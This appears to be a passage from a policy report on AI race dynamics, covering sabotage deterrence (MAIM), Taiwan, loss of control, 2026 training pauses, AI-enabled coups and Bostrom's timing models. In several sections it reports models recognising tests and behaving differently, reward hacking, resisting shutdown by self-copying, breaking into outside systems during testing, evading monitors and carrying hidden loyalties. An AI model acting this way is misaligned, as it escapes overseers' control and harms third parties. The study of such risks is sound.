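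Such a failure would be worst in nuclear command. Several governments have pledged to keep people in control of launch decisions, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would do so. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch. A weaker state that was losing ground might find automation especially attractive, because it would have more reason to fear an attack that left nobody able to order retaliation.

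Letting AI decide could in principle make the decision more rational, but Rendall and colleagues list several reasons for caution. AI advances unevenly, so a system short of superintelligence might do most of the task brilliantly but miss something any official would grasp. The strategist Kenneth Payne argues that a machine built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. An enemy might also trick the AI with inputs designed to mislead it, as researchers have repeatedly done with leading models. And even if people keep the formal right to decide, they may simply accept the machine's advice when a crisis leaves them a few minutes and far more data than they can read.

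### Taiwan's chip industry

A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into war.

If China were behind in the race, the chip industry could give it a motive to blockade or invade Taiwan. American AI companies depend on Taiwanese factories, while American export controls restrict what China can buy from them. If production stopped, the United States might therefore lose more than China. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the supply chain so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years, and China could do so without attacking American territory.

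Stopping Taiwan's chip factories would slow the growth of American companies' computing power over several years, but it would not disable the chips they already have. AI that was rapidly improving its own software could keep doing so on those chips. An attack on Taiwan would therefore work as prevention only if it came early, when the evidence for superintelligence was weakest. China would also lose the Taiwanese chips it still manages to get.

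The United States is deliberately unclear about whether it would fight for Taiwan. The more valuable Taiwan's chips become, the more reason the United States has to fight. That might discourage China from attacking, but it would also make a war harder to contain if China attacked anyway.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes keeping the peace by using the temptation to attack AI projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then at Scale AI.

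Their idea, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), is that any state bidding for dominance through superintelligence must expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished. If the threat is believable, the state will not try. A rival would begin with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. Escalating gradually gives the target a chance to back down.

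Hendrycks and Khoja argue that such sabotage is feasible. The most advanced AI needs data centres that cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide underground because they give off so much heat. Most laboratories also have poor security.

The name MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction) recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power knows that an attack would bring devastating retaliation. But MAIM works by stopping a project early, so it does not require the target of an attack to survive and strike back. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

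*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates a prediction from a recommendation that critics have often treated as one claim. The prediction is that the threat of sabotage will keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone. The recommendation is that people should encourage this arrangement so that both countries advance slowly and safely, which could be bad advice even if the prediction is true.

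#### Seeing what a rival is doing

A state can respond only to what it detects. Wildeford and Delaney note that radar can detect incoming missiles, but a government might hide AI work underground or spread it over many sites. Even if outsiders could see the work, they might not be able to tell how dangerous the resulting AI was. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* raises the same problem.

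Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility into rivals' activities makes any superintelligence race dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that MAIM includes inspections and other forms of verification, and they argue that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand this openness.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) finds the answer circular. A state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but it can get them only by making a threat that already works. To escape the circle, it would have to threaten assets it can see, including some with no clear connection to dangerous AI. Hendrycks and Khoja do not really resolve this. They expect espionage to fill the gap until inspections begin, which is plausible if laboratories stay easy to penetrate but much less so if security improves.

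#### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks proposes fully automated AI research as a red line that would justify sabotage if crossed. He expects that thousands of AIs doing this research would need months to reach superintelligence and that rivals would notice in time.

Abecassis doubts both points. AI may improve itself too quickly for anyone to respond, and a state can approach the line in steps so small that none seems to justify an attack. Ordinary progress in programming also makes AI better at AI research, so a developer can get close to the forbidden capability without aiming for it.

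The second problem is already visible at Anthropic, where Claude's share of the research had reached 26% by August 2026. A foreign government that had vowed to stop "fully automated" research would have had no obvious moment to act by then, and may not have one if the share reaches 50% or 90%.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out where that threshold lies. They also maintain that most projections allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence. The cyberattack example is useful, but it is an easier case because everyone would notice if the power failed across half a country, while the two governments in an AI race might disagree about whether anything had happened.

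#### Whether the threat would stop anyone, or start a war

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND question whether a threat of sabotage would deter anyone. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. A state that expects sabotage to work 70% of the time would still see a 30% chance of success in going ahead, and no chance if it stopped.

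Hendrycks and Khoja recommend aiming the threats at the riskiest methods, such as fully automated research. A state that complied could keep its other AI work, so it would lose less by complying than by being sabotaged. They also argue that MAIM is useful even against a state that refuses to stop, because protecting its project would slow it down and reveal the state's intentions.

Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a determined government but not to stop it. The Stuxnet computer worm, which sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably damaged only about 11% of those it could have hit. In exercises simulating a superintelligence race, he has not seen even unrestricted sabotage halt AI development. Delay may be enough if the leader is only a few months ahead, since losing those months would erase its lead. But the saboteur would have to keep succeeding, and the leader could sabotage it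 in return.

If sabotage is not enough, a government must threaten something worse, and the danger of war grows. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney infer that Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, in which case the United States would have no reason to believe China's threat. Rehman and colleagues worry that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early, and they call such a threat "unilateral and coercive".

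Hendrycks and Khoja regard an attempt at total dominance as the real aggression, and sabotaging it as a form of self-defence. They expect international norms to change as governments understand what superintelligence could do. The norms may change, but the most dangerous period would come before then, when one government saw a project as ordinary business and the other saw the same project as preparation for its own defeat.

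#### Vulnerable or resilient?

MAIM depends on each side's AI projects staying vulnerable to sabotage, and Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect them in ways that look like a drastic escalation. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if states protected their projects anyway, and the projects could withstand hacking and other sabotage, missiles would be the only remaining threat, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

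Two of the RAND critics have since helped develop alternatives based on resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry harder to disrupt, so that an attack on it would achieve less. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance.

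In the worked example, if resilience cuts the declining state's chance of winning now from 50% to 20%, fighting is worth 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, no more than the best result of waiting. But resilience that protects only the leader's projects makes the leader's rise harder to stop. The follower will be safer, and less desperate, only if its own nuclear forces and essential services can also withstand whatever the leader develops.

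### How the dangers of a race interact

Rendall and colleagues argue that a country that races toward superintelligence could lose to its rival, provoke a war or lose control of its own AI. Each of these dangers affects the others.

Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that a comfortable American lead would make AI safer, because the United States could use some of the extra time to solve safety problems. Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to assume China would accept such a lead rather than launch a preventive war. A bigger lead gives the leader more time to be careful, but it also gives the rival more to fear from waiting.

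Fear of losing control of AI can also become a reason for war. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that if a country let AI design its own successors with little supervision, even its allies would have reason for alarm, since an escaped AI could threaten them too. Promising peace would not reassure them, because the government might no longer control the AI. An escaped AI might also exploit the rivalry between countries. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could send copies of itself to foreign governments with little to lose and offer to help them dominate the world.

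Rendall and colleagues note that governments that do not believe in superintelligence are less likely to start a preventive war but more likely to underestimate the risk of losing control of AI. Warning a government about superintelligence could make it more careful with its own AI but also more willing to attack its rival's.

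## What racing does to the risk of losing control of AI

Losing control of AI means that people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems that shape their future. This could happen to a single laboratory with no rivals, so only the added risk can be attributed to a race. A race can add risk because being careful takes time. Even a government that takes superintelligence seriously and wants to be careful with its own AI may fear that a delay will let a rival get ahead.

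### How people could lose control

Developers shape their models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a system receives a reward for doing what its trainers want. The reward depends on what the system does, whatever its reasons. Rendall and colleagues point out that many goals can produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour later. An assistant that values honesty and one that has learned that true answers earn rewards behave alike until a lie would earn a larger reward. Capable systems also find unintended ways to collect rewards, sometimes by knowingly breaking rules.

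Testing can help, but leading models can often recognise a test and sometimes change their behaviour when they do. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new system has harmful aims, and that a test exposes 80% of harmful systems and clears all harmless ones. A system that passes then has about a 2% chance of being harmful. If half of the harmful systems that would have failed recognise the test and behave well, that chance rises to about 6%.

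Money, computing power and protection against a shutdown would help an AI achieve almost any goal. A system with a harmless-sounding goal might therefore resist correction without being malicious or conscious. Stephen Hawking compared people to ants whose anthill is on the site of a hydroelectric project. Shutting the system down would work only until it had copied itself elsewhere or persuaded someone to leave it running.

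### What a race adds

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, AI is safe while it stays within what safety research can handle. *Against racing to AGI* uses a similar model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which tests show how close a system is to the edge of the safe range. Tests help only if the developer can stop when the tests show danger. Competition makes stopping harder, so a race can make tests less useful even if developers run just as many.

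Faster progress also shortens the time researchers have with each generation of AI. Suppose they need ten months with one generation to learn how to make the next one safe. If a new generation arrives every year, they finish with two months to spare. If a race doubles the pace, the next generation arrives after six months, before they have solved the problem. Competing companies may also move people and computing power from safety research to making AI more capable. OpenAI disbanded its "Superalignment" safety team in 2024, and reportedly never gave it the 20% of computing power that the company had promised.

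Supporters of speed reply that safety research needs powerful models, because results from weak systems may not apply to strong ones and a strong system could do some of the research itself. This is a good reason to want access to advanced AI. However, *Against racing to AGI* answers that racing brings each model sooner but leaves less time to use it before the next one replaces it. The case for speed is strongest if early research is nearly worthless and only work on the last few generations of models matters. Even then, researchers would need enough time with those models, and the race would probably be fastest at that point.

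Laws and public debate are safeguards too, but legislatures need time to pass laws, and the public can't debate dangers that companies keep secret. Secrecy also keeps outside researchers from finding flaws. Rendall and colleagues expect rivalry to make it much harder for the United States and China to work together on safety.

The decision to launch may also fall to whoever is least careful, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five developers could each launch a dangerous system, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one will launch it. The developers would face this problem even without a race, but if fear of rivals raises each one's chance of misjudgement to 20%, the overall chance rises to 67%. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aiming at AGI in 37 countries,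 several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

### Promises and break-ins in 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, promising stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous, and has since loosened it. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company originally promised to define its fourth level of protection before releasing a model that required the third, but it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025 without having fully defined the fourth. Anthropic answered that a later revision had replaced that promise.

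Anthropic made a more important change in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Few companies have said so plainly that a close rival is a reason not to pause, and this is the best documentary evidence that racing weakens caution.

Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' systems without authorisation during testing, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic identified three such cases after reviewing 141,000 test runs. Google disclosed its cases, which dated from May, in September after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*. People could still shut these systems down, so this was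 not loss of control in the full sense. But the systems had acted outside their limits at a stage when developers should be watching most closely.

### The pauses

The same year also provides the best evidence that competing companies can stop. In August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to its post "Path to Astra". The company said that meeting its new security standards had caused significant costs and delays to its research, as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Its new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. However, OpenAI's *pacing our model development* explains that other research,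 training and customer products continued.

A second pause followed in September, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into the pause. It must have built the model well before then, so it wasn't responding to OpenAI's difficulties, but the release shows why pausing is uncomfortable while competitors continue. OpenAI later said that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

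OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents attack its defences, and it fixed the flaws they found. On 22 October, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, reported further weaknesses from a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

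In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had worried its researchers and was planned for release in October. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November instead, so the decision delayed its next release by several weeks.

Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities in the summer and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its 31 August post. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Smaller research projects continued and would make up part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A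 six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic still released new models in November.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one. It also points out that the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. The earlier mention makes the announcement less dramatic but more credible, because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks legal trouble.

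Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before using a new leading model for research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. A company that adopts a shorter wait than it believes in seems to be giving up some safety because its rivals would not wait with it.

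So far, companies have paused for days or weeks and continued much of their other work. Nobody has yet shown that a leading company would stop for a year while its competitors carried on.

### Can a lead buy time for safety?

In Situational Awareness (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for a comfortable lead because it would allow such delays. He suggested that the leader could use up part of its lead, perhaps by stopping for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion or by giving much of its computing power to safety research. He thought a two-year lead would leave plenty of margin for this and a two-month lead none.

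Suppose the leader's system has a 15% chance of escaping control if it launches now, and a 10% chance after four months' more work. The rival's system has a 20% chance, and whichever side launches first settles the matter. If *q* is the chance that the rival launches during those four months, the total risk from waiting is

0.2*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) = 0.1 + 0.1*q*.

This is less than 15% only if *q* is below 50%. In general, waiting lowers the risk if *q* is less than the risk reduction from the leader's work divided by the difference between the rival's risk and the leader's reduced risk.

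| Assumptions | Waiting lowers the risk if the chance of being overtaken is below |
|---|---|
| As above | 50% |
| The rival's risk is 30% | 25% |
| Four months' work lowers the leader's risk only to 13% | 29% |
| The rival's risk is 15%, the same as the leader's now | 100% |

Waiting is riskier for the leader when its rival seems more reckless. But if an American push for a bigger lead frightened China into cutting corners, it could undo some of the safety that the lead was meant to provide.

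The result also depends on the assumption that only the first launch matters. If both sides will eventually launch regardless, and their risks are independent, the leader lowers the total risk from 32% to 28% by delaying its launch to do the extra work, even if the rival launches first.

Amodei estimates that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. On those figures, an American company could probably wait four months without a Chinese rival overtaking it, but another American company might well do so. A lead over China would therefore buy little time unless American companies also stopped racing one another. (Other estimates put China closer, which would weaken the argument further.)

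A leader also has to be willing to use its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner took this for granted, although the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people intend. Trump's refusal to give up any of the American lead supports their objection. If a government considers a safe victory by its rival one-fifth as bad as losing control, it will wait only if the chance of being overtaken is below 19%, even though waiting would reduce the risk of losing control at any chance up to 50%. Aschenbrenner himself believes that a lead of only months could be decisive, which makes each of those months harder to give up.

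Companies have a somewhat better record. In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted by Tech Trenches. This comes closest to a real example of Aschenbrenner's argument. But a company that delays a release can still use the model for its own research, so the delay may have reduced Anthropic's sales more than it slowed its progress.

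Like Aschenbrenner's argument, Anthropic's policy since February makes a pause depend on a significant lead. If leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart, such a policy will seldom require anyone to pause. The delay to January is encouraging because, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei announced it while calling even six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race.

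### The case that competition helps

If the risk of losing control is tiny without a race, racing can't add much to it, since doubling a 0.1% risk only raises it to 0.2%. One argument for optimism is that a superintelligence would work out what is morally right. Rendall and colleagues reply that philosophers dispute whether intelligent beings would agree about morality, and that an AI might know what was right and still not do it.

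Amodei has a more practical reason. He thinks the risks depend heavily on how companies build AI, and that good choices can make them very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, but grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. Those safeguards may not work on a system that is better at evading its supervisors than the supervisors are at watching it. Years without disaster could also make people careless, as Rendall and colleagues think has happened with nuclear weapons.

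Competition might improve safety. Businesses don't want to use AI agents that ignore instructions, and GPT-6.1's failure to stay within its authorised scope was partly why OpenAI abandoned it. Amodei adds that companies also compete for employees. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice.

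There is some evidence that AI developers copy each other's precautions. Other leading developers wrote their own versions of Anthropic's 2023 policy, and in September 2026 OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Thezvi reports that neither company has fully kept that promise. He also worries that recruits may praise whatever practice their new employer wants to hear about. Another of his worries is that Anthropic, by staying at the front, encourages its rivals to race to superintelligence as well as to copy its precautions.

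Customers are only a partial safeguard. They can reward reliability they can see, but they cannot tell a trustworthy system from one that behaves well only when checked. They also have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers, and a model that breaks into another organisation's computers may have worked well for its own users. Competition should therefore reduce the everyday failures that annoy buyers, but it does much less to prevent rare disasters that mostly harm other people.

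### Racing, haste or inexperience

The race may not cause everything that goes wrong, even though all the leading developers compete. A company may hurry to please investors without fearing that a rival will reach superintelligence first, and it may make mistakes at any speed because nobody has tested such capable systems before.

Inexperience could explain many of the incidents of 2026. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" in a test by an outside security firm, and a configuration error also preceded OpenAI's September incident. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 incident report from Britain's AI Security Institute, along with OpenAI's own, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules. The institute is a government body that sells no models, so commercial rivalry is unlikely to explain an incident there. Inexperience is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's September incident, because the company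 had already spent weeks strengthening its containment after its July incident.

The clearest proof of racing would be a record of managers refusing a precaution their staff had recommended because a competitor was about to release something. Dates would also help, because if fear of rivals is the cause, testing periods should shrink when a competitor is close and lengthen when the company is well ahead. If the cause is commercial haste, testing periods should follow sales targets and investors' deadlines instead. If the cause is inexperience, failures of the same kind should become less common as developers learn, whatever their rivals are doing. A rule making every company wait equally long would provide another test, since failures caused by racing should become less common once nobody could gain by skipping the wait. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could collect much of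 this evidence if they had the access the companies have promised.

So far, the public evidence mainly shows that AI companies risk falling behind their rivals if they are cautious. Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", and OpenAI wants common standards so that more careful companies are not at a disadvantage. Neither statement links this pressure to a particular break-in.

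## What follows if the winner keeps control

If developers overcome these failures and the first superintelligence does exactly what its operators tell it to do, what happens next depends on who the operators are. If America or China won the race, the instructions could come from a president, a security agency or the executives of a company.

A company that built superintelligence first would have no army, and its government could try to take over the system or shut it down. This would probably be easy at first, but might become impossible once the company's AI was much better than the government's at hacking, planning and designing weapons. A state would already have soldiers and police, so whoever controlled its AI would need fewer new powers to dominate the country. In either case, control could rest with a handful of people inside the organisation.

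### Coups without soldiers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how such a group could take over a country, including an established democracy. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely have them. Plotters need soldiers who will obey them, but soldiers in those countries are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too.

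AI that replaced soldiers and officials would remove this obstacle. Suppose ten officers must all carry out an illegal order, and each independently has a 20% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten comply is about 11%. If obedient machines replace nine of them, the chance rises to 80%. Automating part of an army could be enough, since past coups have needed only a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way. This could happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought the machines. The army might train them to follow both the law and the head of state without deciding which comes first when the two conflict.

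AI could also be secretly loyal to somebody outside the chain of command. A chief executive could tell the AI systems that do a company's research to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to its successors, including eventually one that runs military robots. At present this would take a lot of technical work by people who might report it, but as AI takes over more of that work, fewer people would be in a position to notice.

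A small group might instead have far better AI than everyone else. During an intelligence explosion, holding back a model for even four months, as Anthropic did with Mythos, could give a company's leaders an enormous advantage. The Forethought report estimates that by 2030 a company could run between one and ten billion copies of an AI that needed no more computation than a human brain, each working five times as many hours as a person. Even a thousandth of those copies would be a very large staff for finding legal loopholes, breaking into an army's robots or designing weapons in secret.

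There is little evidence about how likely these scenarios are. *Here Are The Pathways* describes AI-enabled coups as a newly formulated threat on which researchers have done little empirical work. The plotters would also be taking a great risk. A comment on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* points out that they would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and could not easily use people to control it while it did so. If the AI had aims of its own, it could take power from them.

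### What a race adds, and what could check it

A government that fears a rival has a reason to bring its AI developers into one secret project, and to arm machines before it has settled whose orders they should obey. Nobody outside the project would understand the technology well enough to check it for hidden loyalties, and the armed forces would depend on one supplier. The project would also have less reason to share its best systems, because it wouldn't be competing for customers. Still, the Forethought report accepts that centralisation could reduce racing between companies, pay for more safety work and keep out foreign spies. It recommends centralising only if other dangers make it necessary.

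The safeguards it proposes would prevent anyone from directing or altering the AI on their own. Developers would train their systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert hidden loyalties. Outside auditors would search for such loyalties in the models, training data and code, and security rules would apply even to the most senior executives. Armies would divide command of their robots among many officers and buy the robots from several suppliers.

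Having several suppliers helps only if they are independent. If two independent suppliers each have a 5% chance of delivering corrupted systems, and a coup needs both sets of systems to be corrupted, the risk is 0.25%. If both suppliers design their products with the same company's AI, the risk could be close to 5%.

A determined leader could remove some of these safeguards. Davidson and his co-authors reply that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so even removable obstacles would prevent some coups. A race creates a harder problem, because guarding against spies conflicts with guarding against coups. The simplest way to protect a system from foreign spies is to give very few people access to it. But preventing a coup requires auditors, many employees and legislators from every major party to know what the system can do.

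### Whether such power would last

In "AGI and Lock-in" (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a set of goals almost perfectly and build institutions that would pursue them for millions of years or more. They claim only that such lock-in is feasible. In an earlier Cold Takes post, *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky called his own discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and could cite only informal notes by Riedel.

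A dictator's death often brings change because the successor wants different things. But an AI that carried out the dictator's wishes would not age, and new copies could replace any machine that failed. The dictator might not age either, if superintelligence produced the medicine its supporters hope for. Revolt would also become harder, because strikes and desertions would not threaten a government that needed no human workers or soldiers.

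The regime's goals might still change gradually. Computers can keep the written record of those goals from changing by storing several copies and using the version that most of them share. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a particular error, the error appears in most of them about three times in a million. With five copies, this happens about once in a hundred million times.

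Interpretation is harder to preserve, since judges can change what a constitution means without changing its words. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that unchanged copies of the original AI, or of simulated human minds, could settle doubtful cases. But this would require developers to be much better than they are now at making AI do what they intend. These copies might also have no sensible answer to a question nobody had foreseen.

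The most serious objection is that the winner may still have outside rivals. "AGI and Lock-in" assumes an institution strong enough to defend itself against everyone else, but a lead in the race may not become dominance. If it does not, a regime that refused to change might fall behind its rivals. Nuclear weapons could still help it survive for a long time, because permanent tyranny in one country requires much less power than permanent rule over the world.

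A regime has an even chance of lasting a million years only if its risk of falling is no more than about 0.00007% a year, and nobody can predict politics that precisely. For an even chance of lasting 300 years, the risk can be as high as 0.23% a year. The Ottoman dynasty ruled for about six centuries without AI, so a lock-in lasting centuries, which would be long enough to define history, is much more plausible than one lasting a million years.

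### What a good outcome could bring

Dario Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) describes what people might gain from powerful AI if all went well. He suggested that it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. That progress might prevent or cure most infectious diseases and cancers, and perhaps double the human lifespan. He also hoped for very fast economic growth in poor countries.

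Two years later, the most impressive results that outsiders have confirmed are in mathematics. A new drug has to go through trials in patients, which Amodei expected to slow AI down. The economic effects have been small so far, as the survey of executives showed. This record supports the forecast of rapid progress in work that is mostly thinking, but it provides little evidence yet about how quickly AI could cure diseases.

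Rendall and colleagues note that growth on this scale might ease tensions between countries and largely remove scarcity as a cause of conflict. They also cite a dissenting paper, "The mirage of abundance", in which Jens Jørund Tyssedal argues that AI cannot end scarcity. Factories could make more cars and medicines, but some things people fight over, such as control of Jerusalem or a country's presidency, would certainly stay scarce.

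How many people benefited would depend on who controlled the AI. Governments that rely on oil revenue often become less accountable because they do not need their citizens' taxes, and Forethought warns that revenue from AI companies could have the same effect. A ruler who did not need people's taxes or labor would have less reason to give everyone the new medicines, but might still do so.

### What a year of speed is worth

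If superintelligence could save lives, delaying it would cost lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the number of deaths in the world at 170,000 a day. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the roughly 8.3 billion people alive. If superintelligence prevented every death, a year's delay would be worth it to people now alive only if it reduced the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points. (The threshold is somewhat lower if the risk is already high, because some of those who died during the delay would have been killed by the AI anyway. At a 20% risk it is about 0.6 points.)

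The threshold changes a great deal with the number of deaths that AI could prevent and with whose lives count.

| Assumptions | Reduction in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI prevents every death, and only people now alive count | 0.75 percentage points |
| AI prevents half of deaths | 0.37 |
| AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 0.07 |
| AI prevents every death, and ten times as many future people also count | 0.07 |
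| A future of a billion years counts in full | 0.0000001 |

The last row uses the reasoning in Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003). If people could flourish for a billion years, a year's delay would lose only a billionth of that future, while extinction would lose all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of ten million years.

Even someone who values the lives of all future people should not wait indefinitely, because other catastrophes could happen in the meantime. If those catastrophes had a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, and superintelligence would remove that danger, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to be justified. A lasting tyranny could also ruin most of the future, so making one less likely would be another benefit of delay.

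#### The surgery comparison

Bostrom's 2026 paper considers only people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that AI kills everyone at once, an immediate launch increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, or *x* is below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

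Averaging lifespans hides how extreme this gamble is. The calculation would favour a launch even at a 96% risk of killing everyone, because people would live so long in the other 4% of cases. Bostrom then considers models in which each additional year of life is worth less than the one before, and in which people can wait for safety research to reduce the risk. When a delay is best, it is usually shorter than ten years. An early launch makes more sense if safety research is very fast or very slow, because the danger either disappears quickly or hardly falls with waiting. Bostrom often favours reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it.

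The best delay depends heavily on the death rate. If the risk of death were constant and people had 40 years left on average, 2.5% would die each year. That is more than three times the actual rate of 0.75%, which is low because most people now alive are far from old age. The table shows the effect in a simplified version of the model, where the risk of extinction starts at 20% and the best delay is the one that gives a person now alive the greatest chance of surviving until a successful launch.

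| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay if 0.75% of people die each year | Best delay if 2.5% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none |
| 10% | 10 years | 5 months |
| 50% | 4 years | 2½ years |
| 90% | 1.8 years | 1.3 years |

The true answer lies between the two columns, because people alive today would age while they waited. When safety research is fairly slow, assuming a constant death rate of 2.5% changes the result from waiting several years to launching almost at once.

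People of different ages also have different interests. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying within a year, and an 80-year-old about 5%. If both cared only about their own survival, the younger one would accept a year's delay for a very small improvement in safety, but the older one would want an improvement of several percentage points. Many of the leaders who will make the decision are closer to 80 than to 20. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people should accept even more.

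In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for acceleration, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he reaches 65. In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, a critic complained that the calculation assumes away almost every moral and practical problem but that people will quote it in favour of speed anyway. Someone, apparently Bostrom, replied that he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered, though it might form part of a more plausible view. In his note introducing the paper online, Bostrom wrote that he had also planned to analyse the best timing for reducing existential risk but had left that for later work.

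His paper supports building superintelligence reasonably soon, which is different from racing to build it. Roussel and colleagues attributed a 15% risk of disaster to racing. If that disaster were extinction, racing would have to bring superintelligence forward by about 20 years to be worth it to people now alive, even if AI could prevent every death. Nothing in the current competition suggests that racing saves that much time.

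### One winner or several

A single winner would have no one left to race against, so it could be patient, but nobody could correct its mistakes. Several near-equal powers could expose one another's abuses and shelter one another's dissidents.

Suppose any power with superintelligence has a 30% chance of becoming a tyranny. With one winner, there is a 30% chance that the whole world falls under it. With five independent powers, there is an 83% chance that at least one becomes a tyranny, but only about a 0.2% chance that all five do, making tyranny worldwide. The powers would not be fully independent, however, since methods of surveillance spread and one country might conquer the others.

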